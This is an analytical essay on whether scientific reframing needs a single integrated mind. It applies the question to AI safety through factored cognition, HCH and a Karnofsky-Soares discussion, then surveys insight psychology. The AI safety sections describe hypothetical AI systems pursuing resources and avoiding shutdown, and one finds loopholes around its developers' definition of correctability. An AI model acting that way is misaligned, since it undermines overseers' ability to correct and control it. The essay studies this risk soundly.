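# Conceptual reframing in scientific breakthroughs, and whether it takes one mind

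## The argument that breakthroughs need one mind

Conceptual reframing means replacing one description of a problem with another. A description specifies the problem's elements, the moves a solver may make and what would count as a solution. Most problem solving searches within the existing description. The discoveries people remember often seem to have changed the description itself, as when Albert Einstein set aside the question of how bodies move through the ether and asked what it means for two events to be simultaneous.

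Many people believe that only somebody who sees the whole problem can reframe it. The question is whether a group can discover that everyone has been looking at a problem the wrong way if each member sees only a small part of it. A thousand clerks can divide up a census, but it is much less clear whether they could divide up the invention of relativity.

In AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, a practical plan hangs on the answer. Researchers would like AI systems to do much of the hardest safety research, and they would like to have that research before anyone builds a system they cannot trust. If many small and harmless pieces of work can add up to a breakthrough, they might get their wish. Some people in the field think they won't, and their reasoning comes to this:

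1. Some problems that matter, such as making advanced AI safe, need breakthroughs.
2. Breakthroughs come from reframing the whole problem.
3. Reframing needs an integrated mind: a single thinker, human or artificial, that can bring everything relevant to bear on the problem and revise any part of it. Nobody can assemble a reframing from subtasks, pieces of work whose doers do not see the whole.
4. Such a mind must pursue goals.
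5. A mind that pursues goals this capably is dangerous.

Conclusion: the weakest AI able to make the breakthroughs is already dangerous.

The conclusion concerns the weakest such AI because a careful laboratory might otherwise hope to build a system just clever enough to solve the safety problem, put it to work on that, and only then build more capable systems. If the conclusion is true, this plan has no safe place to pause, because any system clever enough to help would already be dangerous to switch on.

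This argument is a reconstruction from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment researcher John Wentworth and several others. (Alignment means getting an AI to aim at what its makers intend.) No single text states the argument in this form, and it would be unfair to attribute all five lines to any one of these writers. The parts come from two partly overlapping debates, one about whether people can split hard thinking into small pieces and the other about what goes on inside an AI that can do original research.

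### Buying research in small pieces

Suppose a laboratory wants a new theory of how to keep AI systems under control. It could ask one very capable AI for the theory and then try to judge the answer, which might run to hundreds of pages that no human can follow. Or it could break the request into thousands of small questions, give each to a less capable AI with no information about the others, and have people check the answers one at a time. The second approach is attractive because a person can tell whether a small answer is right, and an AI given only one small question has very little information with which to plan anything.

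Decomposition means splitting a problem into subtasks whose answers combine to answer the whole problem. To learn whether a drug shortens colds, for example, a manager might have one assistant find the trials, another copy out the recovery times and a third calculate the averages. Each subtask is done by a person, or a single call to an AI model, without seeing the whole problem. The second assistant can copy out recovery times without knowing what the drug is for. Subtasks must also be small, because otherwise any problem could be trivially decomposed by giving all of it to one person.

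Factored cognition is the proposal to solve hard problems in general through many small, separate pieces of thinking. Under this proposal, a few thousand strangers with 15 minutes each might produce a sound survey of a field that none of them has studied. The 15-minute limit comes from *Factored Cognition*, the page on which the research organisation Ought set out its project. Ought asks the reader to think of all the questions that a person with a computer can answer in that time. There are many, but someone new to the relevant physics could not learn enough in 15 minutes to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Ought wanted to know whether difficult problems could be solved through small contributions from people "who don't know the big picture".

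The link to safety is clearest in Ought's primer on the same subject, which contrasts two ways to build a machine learning system. Developers can train a system end to end and supervise only its final results, which shows them whether an answer looked good but little about how the system reached it. Or they can build the system out of steps that people understand, and supervise those steps directly. The second approach requires factored cognition, because developers can't supervise the steps until someone has divided the reasoning into them.

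The purest version of the idea is a thought experiment that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016 and named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Ben Pace's account, *Humans Consulting HCH*, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The result is a tree of Hughs, each of whom deals with one question and passes on the parts he cannot manage. If every Hugh has only a short time, the tree is factored cognition taken to its limit. Christiano's larger proposal, iterated amplification, is to train AI systems in stages to do what such a tree would do. He hopes that no stage would require anyone to trust a mind much more capable than the overseers already available.

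Premise 3, that nobody can assemble a reframing from subtasks, amounts to the claim that the Hughs could not do it. Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), where Christiano attributed their disagreement to "the decomposability of cognitive work". Wentworth has objected that a single part that resists splitting can spoil the whole scheme. The essay *Intuition* quotes an example from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. On hearing a hard problem, Ramanujan would feel that the answer ought to be a continued fraction, ask himself which one, and have it. Shah remarked that this "does not sound very decomposable".

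*Intuition* argues that Ramanujan's flash was unusually large, but that it is ordinary for a thinker not to see the working behind an answer. A person who reads "8 times 5" gets "forty" without watching any calculation, and a person who catches a ball doesn't see the working that put the hand in the right place. Some steps in any thinker are indivisible from that thinker's point of view. This is also true in HCH, where a Hugh who has all the answers from below still has to solve his own question in his own head. Both sides therefore accept that some steps can't be split, but they disagree about how large those steps must be. Premise 3 has to mean that for a reframing, the step is as large as the problem.

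### An AI that can do original research

Premises 2, 4 and 5 appear together most clearly in a discussion that barely mentions subtasks. In late 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had a long Slack exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI, which he wrote up as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). Both wanted AI that could do what they called needle-moving research, and they agreed that this meant many novel insights and a readiness to challenge existing paradigms, well beyond helping programmers finish their code. Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to that level would by default make it dangerous. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely.

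To explore the disagreement, they imagined a training method that Karnofsky chose because it was mild. An AI learns to predict, and so to imitate, a human alignment researcher called Alice. This is easy while Alice is decoding a neural network's neurons one after another, because a shallow pattern is enough to predict her. Once she has decoded them all, she must work out how they fit together, or whether to redo the whole procedure, and she has no plan to follow. In Soares's view, an AI can follow Alice past this point only if it has acquired the habits she relies on: asking what the larger aim is, gaining general knowledge, keeping options open, and finding and removing obstacles. An AI without those habits would work aimlessly. It might decode the first neuron again, or write at length without getting any closer to the next step.

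Those habits worry Soares. They help with almost any goal, good or bad, which is why the field calls their targets convergent instrumental subgoals. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are other examples. He expects an AI to learn the habits more readily than a dependable aversion to terrible acts, and he expects them to carry over further than that aversion into unfamiliar territory. Needle-moving research leads into such territory because, as he put it, the AI "probably had to invent new ways of seeing the problems".

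A comment on the same discussion describes how one mental move could produce both. A researcher who finds that X is impossible does well to ask why she wanted X and how else she might achieve that goal, which is often how a reframing starts. Suppose developers have told an AI to make itself correctable by humans, and it discovers that their definition of correctable cannot be met. If it asks the same question, it will look for other ways to satisfy whatever it is really aiming at. If that aim only roughly matches what the developers intended, the AI is likely to find loopholes where the two differ.

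The commenter gives all this much less weight than Soares does, for a reason that bears on premise 2, that breakthroughs come from reframing. The commenter reads Soares as saying that the slow and decisive part of research is noticing that one's model is wrong and letting go of it. The commenter thinks the slow part is finding useful pieces of a correct model among an enormous number of candidates, and that replacing the faulty parts of the old model then goes fairly quickly. The two share a good deal of worry about AI research but disagree about what research mostly consists of. A series of transcribed conversations between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky opens with a related distinction, between deep and shallow problem solving.

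Premise 4 is that such a mind must have goal-directed agency, which means choosing thoughts or actions for their expected contribution to an outcome. A cook who is told only to have a cake ready by four, and who borrows eggs next door on finding none in the kitchen, shows more of it than a cook who follows a recipe line by line. The cake example comes from Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett's *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), which makes the fullest case for the premise. Gillen and Barnett argue that a task such as curing cancer, or repeating something on the scale of the Manhattan Project, has a vast number of possible courses of action, very few of which succeed. People can specify the outcome they want but cannot list the steps, and the obstacles are varied and mostly unforeseeable. An AI could not store a response to every obstacle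 in advance, because the computation would be enormous and it would still have no response to a new kind of obstacle. It does better to keep the outcome fixed and work out a response to each obstacle as it arises. They conclude that an AI that can do this behaves approximately as though it were choosing its actions for their consequences.

Gillen and Barnett thus infer goal pursuit from the difficulty of the work, without relying on reframing or integrated minds. They do remark that much of science is hard to do in parallel, because each discovery changes what is worth doing next. That claim is weaker than premise 3, since work that has to happen in sequence could still be divided among many workers, each doing a short part. They also believe premise 1 holds for AI safety, where they expect useful research on alignment to need unexplored mathematical models that build on one another, along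 with experiments and very large feats of engineering. But they say their main argument does not depend on that premise.

### What sort of claim each premise is

Premise 2, that breakthroughs come from reframing the whole problem, is a question for historians and psychologists. Historians can study what Einstein or Ramanujan did and in what order, and psychologists can watch how people get unstuck on puzzles. Premise 1 also relies on history, but it is partly a forecast. Nobody has yet solved the problem of making advanced AI safe, so we can at most get a sense from past problems of which were solved by patient, incremental work and which were not.

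Premise 3 mixes two claims. The first, that reframings have happened in one person's mind, is again about history and psychology. The second, that they cannot happen any other way, is a claim of impossibility. One clear case of a reframing put together from subtasks would refute the second claim, whereas a long list of solitary geniuses would show only how people have usually worked. Experiments in splitting problems can turn up such a case. A failure to find one would be weaker evidence than a success, because somebody may have chosen a poor way to split the problem.

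Premise 4 involves both a logical argument, made by Gillen and Barnett, and an empirical question about how AI systems behave when they make discoveries. Premise 5 is mostly a question about AI behaviour. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that an AI would be dangerous if it had the power to disempower humanity should it aim to, pursued instrumental subgoals such as control of resources, and did not reliably avoid obviously unintended acts, such as building and releasing a bioweapon. Premise 4 establishes at most the second of these conditions. The power has to come from the capability that breakthroughs require, and the unreliability needs a separate argument about how developers train AI systems.

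The conclusion follows logically from the premises, but only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout. "Integrated" has to mean the same in premise 4 as in premise 3. "Goals" is more likely to shift in meaning, because the definition of goal-directed agency covers choosing thoughts as well as actions. A mathematician who tries one lemma because it looks more likely than another to finish a proof is pursuing a goal, even if she wants nothing outside the proof. If premise 4 establishes only this kind of goal, premise 5 has to be true of minds that have no other kind.

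The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the numbered list, that whatever forces a human discoverer to hold the whole problem would also force an AI to do so. The assumption is necessary because nearly all the historical and psychological evidence for premises 2 and 3 is about humans, who forget things, tire, and cannot copy themselves, while the conclusion is about machines.

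## What it is to reframe a problem

The premises about breakthroughs assume that reframing a problem differs from working harder on it. Psychologists can state this difference fairly exactly, in terms that go back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972). VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, explains their theory with a puzzle he gave to a nine-year-old he calls Cathy. Three men named Large, Medium and Small, who weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, must cross a river in a boat that holds only 200 pounds. Before Cathy could look for an answer, she had to know where everyone starts, which moves are allowed and how she would recognise success. She also had to decide what to ignore. She never mentioned the current, and she seems to have assumed that nobody may swim.

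All of this makes up Cathy's description of the problem, which psychologists call a representation. A representation determines a search space, the set of states a solver can reach under it. Cathy's has at most 16 states, because each of the three men and the boat must be on one bank or the other. Five crossings solve the puzzle: Medium and Small go over, Small brings the boat back, Large crosses alone, Medium brings the boat back, and Medium and Small cross together. Searching means looking for a path through such a space, while reframing means replacing the representation, which changes the space itself. Cathy would have begun to reframe the puzzle if she had asked whether Large could hold on to the back of the boat and swim.

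People can't see the whole of their own search space. VanLehn points out that someone who has solved a puzzle several times may still be unable to estimate how many states it has. A surprising answer may therefore have been in the original search space all along, so surprise alone is poor evidence that someone has reframed the problem.

### The mutilated checkerboard

The standard example is a puzzle the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. An 8-by-8 checkerboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, leaving 62. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover the board exactly?

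Most people start by laying dominoes. Under this representation, the elements are squares and dominoes, a move puts a domino on two free neighbouring squares, and a solution is a full board. The first domino alone can go in 108 places. Every attempt ends with squares left over, and the solver learns very little from the failure, because some other arrangement might have worked. No arrangement covers the board with two squares removed, though one seems likely to exist because the complete board of 64 squares can be covered in 12,988,816 ways. A solver who only places dominoes has to exhaust the possibilities to be sure that none works. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who studied the puzzle in *In Search of Insight* (1990), put the exhaustive search at 758,148 domino placements, which would take nearly nine days at one placement a second.

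Diagonally opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing two of them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, wherever it is placed. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour, so they cannot cover the cut board.

This changes every part of the representation. The elements are now two totals, 32 and 30. Placing a domino anywhere reduces each total by one, and a covering would reduce both to zero. The search space shrinks to a single sequence of states, from 32 and 30 down to 2 and 0, with no choices between moves. The solver now asks whether a covering is possible instead of how to find one.

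Computer scientists have measured how much the representation of this puzzle can matter. In 1964 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed it as a test for theorem-proving programs. The usual version has a true-or-false variable for each pair of neighbouring squares, which is true if a domino covers both, and rules requiring exactly one domino to cover each square. It doesn't include the squares' colours. The program can then reason by resolution, which combines two statements into a third. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) notes that any resolution proof that the dominoes won't fit must grow exponentially with the size of the board.

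The obstacle disappears once the program may define new variables that stand for combinations of old ones. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) describes compact proofs for boards 1,000 squares on a side, which rely on arithmetic with remainders after division by 3. At that size, reusable lemmas make the proofs more than nine times smaller. Arithmetic helps because the rule for each square can be written as an equation that sets the number of dominoes on it to 1. Adding the equations for the 32 squares of one colour and subtracting those for the other 30 leaves 0 = 2, because each possible domino position touches one square of each colour and so cancels out. A program that cancels variables one after another can reach this contradiction without any notion of colour, but people decided to have programs treat the rules as equations.

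### What helped people see it

Kaplan and Simon gave each subject one of four boards: a blank one, one with ordinary alternating colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter" instead. When a subject seemed stuck, the experimenters offered a hint. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one, and needed one hint on average, compared with 3.14 for the blank-board group. The other two groups fell in between. Bread and butter are plainly different things that come in pairs, whereas people are so used to the colours on a checkerboard that they can easily take them for decoration.

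*Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?* (Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich, 1995) reports that the fast solvers also noticed invariants, features that stay the same from one attempt to the next, sooner and in greater variety. Anyone who places 30 dominoes can notice a useful one, that the two squares left over always have the same colour.

These experiments are good evidence that a small change in what people attend to can replace a lot of searching. They are weaker evidence about where a new representation comes from, since the experimenters who wrote "bread" and "butter" on the squares already knew the answer.

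Whether the colour argument counts as a reframing also depends on who is solving the problem. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the solution is on the doorstep*, compared chess players with people who don't play. The chess players solved the checkerboard problem more often, but reported a weaker Aha experience, the feeling of sudden understanding. On a puzzle about coins, where chess knowledge was no use, the two groups did about equally well and reported similar Aha experiences. A natural reading is that chess players already include the colour of the squares in their description of the problem. A solution is therefore a reframing only relative to a starting point. An AI that has read most of what people have written may start from a very different place than a human researcher, so what was a reframing for the researcher could be routine for the AI.

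### What reframing is not

Reframing a problem means changing its description. Many people say creative thinking is combining known ideas, but that only tells us where the ideas came from, not whether the description changed. The colour argument combines two ideas every adult knows, colouring and counting. A mathematician who finishes a proof by joining two published lemmas has also combined known ideas, but may have left the description of the problem exactly as it was. This distinction matters for judging the AI proofs of 2026 that combine known ideas.

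Reframing differs from abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for guessing an explanation for something observed. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles is using abduction, but she is choosing from a list of diseases she learned as a student. She would be reframing if she came to suspect that two diseases on the list were one. Reframing also doesn't have to explain an observation, as when someone counts the colours on a checkerboard.

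Thomas Kuhn's paradigm change is the idea most often confused with reframing. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, standards and model solutions, and that they occasionally replace the paradigm after failures accumulate. Paradigm change happens to a community, and it can come long after one person reframes the problem. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s. A person can also reframe a problem without changing any science, as everyone who solves the checkerboard does. Kuhn's account gives the one-mind view some support, because he thought that a new paradigm often comes first to one person deep in a crisis, though he was equally clear that one person's idea is not yet a revolution.

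Reframings also differ greatly in size. In a small one, the solver adds a new move and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. In the nine-dot problem, for example, people must join a 3-by-3 grid of dots with four connected straight lines. Most keep their lines inside the grid, where no solution exists, but those who succeed extend a line past the edge.

A new description goes further, because the solver picks out different elements. The checkerboard is one example, and the ten-penny problem is another. In *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, Öllinger, Fedor and colleagues (2016) asked 120 people to arrange ten pennies in five rows of four. It helps to move lines instead of pennies, with a penny wherever two lines cross. The researchers point out that thinking in lines makes the search space smaller, whereas the new move in the nine-dot problem makes it bigger. They also found that getting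 past the unhelpful assumptions was necessary but not sufficient, because people still needed a good way to search, such as making each new line cross all the others.

The highest level of reframing introduces a new basic concept that the solver could not have stated in the old vocabulary. Before the chemist Joseph Black's work in the 1760s, people commonly treated heat and temperature as the same thing. Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer, which makes sense only if heat and temperature are separate quantities. After that, anyone could measure how much heat it takes to melt a pound of ice.

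The boundaries are blurry, but the scale shows a gap in the evidence. Psychologists' puzzles sit at the low end and in the middle, because a puzzle that needed a new basic concept would be no use in a one-hour experiment, while Premise 3 matters most at the top. A group that successfully split up the checkerboard problem might still be unable to invent the distinction between heat and temperature, and failure on the checkerboard might be due to bad instructions.

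### Reframing as a search among representations

Kaplan and Simon themselves raise a serious difficulty for setting reframing against search. In their view, a solver who gets stuck moves up a level and searches among representations, much as she had been searching among placements, so noticing the colours is not a special kind of mental act. Each representation has its own search space. The solver picks one, works in it for a while, and goes back for another if nothing looks promising. Rules of thumb, such as "notice invariants", guide her choice. If Kaplan and Simon are right, reframing is itself a search, and it differs only in level from the search for domino placements.

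Wolf and colleagues object that the theory can't be proved wrong. Whatever a solver does, a theorist can always add another representation or rule of thumb to account for it. Even a theory in which nobody ever changes representation would fit, as a higher space with a single point in it. Öllinger and colleagues make the related complaint that theories of this family explain how people narrow a search and realise it is failing, but not how they come up with the new search space. Kaplan and Simon admitted as much, and listed what triggers the shift among the things researchers still had to discover.

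These objections are fair, and they mean that "search among representations" is closer to a way of talking than to an explanation. Still, the idea somewhat weakens premise 3. One reason for believing that only an integrated mind can reframe a problem is the feeling that reframing is a leap rather than a series of steps, but nothing in the definition supports this. And if finding a representation is a kind of search, people can divide at least some of the work.

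With the checkerboard, for example, you could show a clerk ten failed attempts, each with 30 dominoes on the board, and ask what the two uncovered squares have in common. The clerk can answer "they're the same colour" without knowing what the puzzle is. The question is a proper subtask, and its answer is most of the solution.

Another proof, by the mathematician Shmuel Winograd, is even easier to divide among workers because each needs only one row of the board. The top row has seven squares. Dominoes lying within the row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick out into the row below. The second row has eight squares, an odd number of which are already taken, so again an odd number of dominoes must stick out below. The worker on each row needs to hear only "odd" or "even" from the row above. An odd number of dominoes crosses each of the seven boundaries between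 rows, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same reasoning on columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total number of dominoes must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31.

But somebody had to decide to ask the clerk about the uncovered squares, and to ask the row workers about odd and even. Those who think the work can be divided must still explain where such questions come from. A manager cannot work through a complete list of representations, because no such list exists. Kaplan and Simon wrote that humans "are not equipped with generators for searching the space of 'all possible representations'".

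Sharing out the search may also not be decomposition. If ten people each try a different representation of the checkerboard, each of them still has to hold the whole puzzle in their head. This seems workable only because anyone can absorb the puzzle in a minute. If a problem took years to learn, each of the ten would need those years. What remains of premise 3 is the claim that nobody can judge whether a new representation is any good without checking it against everything the problem involves, and the checkerboard is too small to test that claim.

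### The danger of hindsight

Plus Magazine's *Puzzle page 85* presents the checkerboard as a classic problem that becomes simple once you find the trick. This simplicity in hindsight is part of what makes reframings hard to study. People who know the trick struggle to recall how the problem looked without it, and they explain how the problem was solved by describing the trick.

Almost any success can be described as a reframing. An engineer who tests 40 alloys and finds that the last one works can say that she stopped thinking about strength and started thinking about corrosion. She may be right, but she would probably have told a similar story if she had tested the alloys in an arbitrary order. Discoverers' own reports don't help much. PsyBlog's *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso* notes that they usually come many years after the event, and describes a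 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier in which even recent memory failed. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie the ends together. The solution was to set one swinging. When people were stuck, Maier gave them a hint by brushing against a cord. Most of those who then solved the puzzle did not mention the hint when he asked how they had done it.

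A claim that somebody reframed a problem is therefore much stronger if it rests on evidence from before the answer was known, such as notebooks, letters, or recordings of the solver thinking aloud, which Kaplan and Simon used. It should also give some reason to think that the answer was out of practical reach under the old representation, and not just undiscovered. The checkerboard problem is unusual because a mathematical result supports this, though only for one method of proof.

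Without such evidence, premise 2 risks being true by definition. If a historian can call any breakthrough a reframing after the fact, then "breakthroughs come from reframing" rules nothing out, and nobody can use it to predict what an AI will need. Sceptics can make the same mistake by calling any discovery a mere combination because its ingredients were familiar. They could say this of the colour argument, even though people who fail to solve the checkerboard problem already know how to count and what colour the squares are.

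## How people restructure a problem, and whether it happens at once

Psychologists use "restructuring" to mean a change in how a person represents a problem, and "insight" to mean solving a problem that way. Both ideas come from the Gestalt school, a group of early twentieth-century German psychologists who studied how people perceive wholes. Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees give up jumping for a banana and then stack boxes underneath it. Karl Duncker asked people to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks, which is hard until they see the box as a shelf. Max Wertheimer studied the difference between a child who sees why a parallelogram has the same area as a rectangle and a child who has only memorised the formula.

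In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) recall that this tradition compared restructuring a problem to looking at a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip, so that the nearest face becomes the farthest. The cube flips all at once. If restructuring works the same way, it is hard to see how anyone could divide it into steps. Psychologists have since proposed more detailed mechanisms and tried to measure whether the change is that sudden.

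### Constraints and chunks

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson asked why people get stuck on puzzles that they eventually solve without help, since they must have had the necessary knowledge all along.

His answer, representational change theory, is that people interpret a new problem through their past experience, which brings some ideas and methods to mind and leaves others dormant. The active ones determine the search space. If that space contains no solution, the solver runs out of things to try and reaches an impasse. A new representation of the problem can then activate dormant knowledge, and the answer may follow within seconds.

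Ohlsson and his colleagues describe two ways the representation of a problem can change. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops a rule that the problem never imposed. For example, someone who has to get through a locked door in an emergency may drop the usual rule against damaging doors and look for an axe instead of a key. In chunk decomposition, the solver breaks a familiar pattern into its parts. The theory treats both as the mind's responses to repeated failure, and neither has to be deliberate.

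Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues tested the theory with matchstick arithmetic in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (1999). Matchsticks on a screen form a false equation in Roman numerals, and the solver must make it true by moving one stick without discarding it. Twenty students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each equation, and later got a second set of the same kinds.

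| False equation | Solution | What has to change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Two numbers | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number, and the plus sign | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The plus sign, and the form of the equation | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | X, which becomes V | 140 s | 42 s |

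At school, people learn that they can't simply change a number in an equation. This constraint affects only one small part of the equation, and most people dropped it quickly. Fewer thought of changing the plus sign. To solve III = III + III, they had to turn the upright stick of the plus sign on its side, making a second equals sign. The result, III = III = III, is true but involves no calculation, and people expect an equation to involve one. More than half of the students ran out of time. The theory had predicted this order because it holds that people are slower to drop a constraint if dropping it disrupts more of their representation of the problem.

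The equation with XI tests whether people can break up a chunk. Its solution changes only a number, as in the easiest kind, but the solver has to see X as two crossed sticks, one of which can slide sideways to form a V. X is harder to split than VII because its two slanted lines mean nothing in arithmetic, whereas V and I are numerals themselves. Three quarters of the students solved this equation. In a later experiment with 78 students in Chicago, 96% solved the easiest kind and 90% the kind that needs a minus sign, but fewer than half solved either of the other two.

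The differences between the four kinds almost disappeared in the second set, and the hardest kind became the quickest. The researchers attribute this to a constraint staying relaxed once someone has relaxed it. To check that people weren't just recognising a similar equation, the researchers varied the numerals and the order of the symbols for the Chicago students. This had no measurable effect on how many equations the students solved, and only a small effect on how fast they solved the harder ones.

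However, the experimenters told the answer to everyone who ran out of time, so many of the people who later solved the hardest kind quickly had never restructured it on their own. This makes the second set weaker evidence about how people find a new representation, but it shows how easily they can learn one from someone else, since a sentence was enough to explain a change that most people couldn't make in five minutes.

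A more recent experiment supports the idea that the difficulty comes from how people see the symbols. Macchi, Inglese and Caravona (2026), in *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?*, gave one group the equation I = II + II in ordinary print and another group a picture of it in real matchsticks. Significantly more people solved it from the picture, probably because they could see that the plus sign was one stick lying across another, which broke up the chunk for them. In a separate experiment with a different puzzle, letting people handle the objects made no significant difference.

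### Search that fails and then widens

Other psychologists think that people restructure a problem without any special process, by searching in the ordinary way, noticing that they are failing, and then searching more widely. In 2001 James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle turned this idea into a precise model of the nine-dot problem. They called its central process progress monitoring.

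In the model, the solver chooses each line for the number of new dots it covers and then checks whether that number is good enough. The test is the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. At the start there are nine dots and four lines, so a line has to cover at least 2.25 dots on average. Suppose the solver goes along the top row, down the right side and back along the bottom:

- The first line covers three dots, which passes the test. Six dots remain for three lines.
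- The second covers two new dots, exactly the two required. Four dots remain for two lines.
- The third also covers two new dots, again exactly enough. Two dots remain for one line.
- The last line can reach only one of them.

In the nine-dot problem, a wrong attempt can seem to be working until the final line. A correct solution can start along the same top row but continue past the corner, and its four lines then cover three, two, two and two new dots. Solvers who judge progress by the number of new dots covered can't tell the two paths apart for the first three lines. They have no reason to try other kinds of line, such as one that ends where there is no dot, until they discover that their attempt will fail. People who can picture several lines ahead discover this sooner.

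According to this model, a puzzle is hard when bad moves look like good ones. *Dynamics and Constraints in Insight Problem Solving* (Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor, 2002) tested this idea with a puzzle in which people must move two of eight coins so that every coin touches exactly three others. The solution is to form two groups, each with one coin resting on top of three. The researchers expected people to make opening moves that looked like progress but guaranteed failure. Fewer people solved the puzzle when the starting arrangement offered such moves.

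The same three researchers also report three experiments in which visual hints failed to help people solve the nine-dot problem (*When insight just won't come*, Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor, 2001). If the only difficulty were that people imagine a square around the dots, a hint that weakened this assumption should have let them solve it. Defenders of representational change can reply that a puzzle may involve several constraints at once. The ten-penny study by Öllinger and colleagues also suggests more than one difficulty, because people who had got past the unhelpful assumptions still needed a good way to search.

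I think the two theories compete less than their authors' experiments suggest.

Each theory was tested on puzzles that suit it. Supporters of representational change used matchstick equations, which take a single move and so leave hardly any progress to monitor. Supporters of progress monitoring used the nine-dot problem, which takes four lines and gives the solver plenty of time to be misled. A person could easily notice failure by monitoring progress and then relax a constraint in response. Progress monitoring explains when people start looking for another approach, and representational change explains what they are likely to find first.

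The progress model is relevant to premise 3, that nobody can assemble a reframing from subtasks, because it separates noticing a failure from finding the remedy. Someone who had never seen the grid could divide the number of dots left by the number of lines left and report that the plan had failed. The model explains less about how people find a new kind of line.

### How sudden the change is

Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, point out that most proposed criteria for an "insight problem" depend on the aha experience, while researchers often infer that an insight has occurred because someone solved an insight problem. To avoid this circularity when studying when people restructure a problem, researchers need measurements from before the solution.

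In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe had people rate their "warmth", or how close they felt to a solution, at intervals while they worked on problems. According to *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018), warmth in that study rose step by step on algebra and on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, and more suddenly on classic insight puzzles. Unlike people doing routine mathematics, those about to solve an insight puzzle could not tell that they were close.

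Metcalfe and Wiebe had sorted the puzzles into types in advance. Kizilirmak and colleagues instead used one type of riddle and asked people after each one whether they had an aha experience. Each riddle gave three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and asked for a fourth that combines with all of them ("horse"). Thirty-six people rated their warmth, or how close they felt to the answer, from 0 to 4 about every five seconds for up to 30 seconds. Between the third-to-last rating and the last, warmth rose by an average of 2.59 points when people later reported an aha experience, and by 1.43 when they didn't.

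The difference is large, but five-second gaps are too long to show whether warmth stayed flat until the final jump or was already rising slowly. The riddles that took exactly four ratings showed no difference, though that comparison included few people. Other researchers' earlier study of magic tricks also found no difference in warmth between solutions with and without an aha experience.

Warmth is also only a feeling about progress, so a solution could be taking shape while the solver feels no closer to it. In 1994 Francis Durso and colleagues looked for signs of this with a riddle. A customer asks a bartender for water, the bartender aims a shotgun at him, and the customer thanks him and leaves. (He had hiccups, and the fright cured them.) As people worked on the riddle, they rated how closely pairs of words were related. Their ratings for the pairs that mattered to the solution rose gradually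 before they had the answer.

In *Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer*, Bieth, Kenett and colleagues (2024) returned to the riddle and added three others. They had people rate all 190 pairs among 20 words before and after trying to solve a riddle, and analysed the ratings of 80 people. Among those who succeeded, words relevant to the solution moved closer together, and so did words that had started far apart. The researchers warn that the first change may only reflect knowing the answer, since anyone who has heard about the hiccups will connect "fear" with "remedy". They think the second change helped people find the answer. Because people gave ratings only before and after their attempt, the study can't show how quickly either change happened.

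Eye movements give a finer record. In *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023) recorded where 61 people looked as they tried to correct VI = VI + VI, which is solved by changing the plus sign to an equals sign. About a third solved it within five minutes. The researchers divided each person's time into ten equal parts and measured how much of each part the person spent looking at the plus sign. Solvers and non-solvers spent much the same share of time on it until near the end, when the solvers' attention to it rose sharply.

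A standard analysis of variance fits a smooth trend to the whole period, so a jump at the end raises the earlier estimates and can look like a gradual climb. Change-point analysis instead estimates when the trend breaks, and it placed the solvers' break about 90% of the way through the period.

This is weaker evidence for sudden restructuring than it may seem. The researchers chose data with a sudden jump to illustrate the method, and the same four people had reported in 2019 that restructuring on such a problem was gradual. A tenth of the solving time is also enough for many small steps. For someone who took four minutes, it is 24 seconds. Graf and colleagues describe another eye-tracking study, on anagrams, in which people gradually stopped looking at an irrelevant letter several seconds before they had the solution. The pattern was the same whether or not the answer seemed to come to them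 suddenly.

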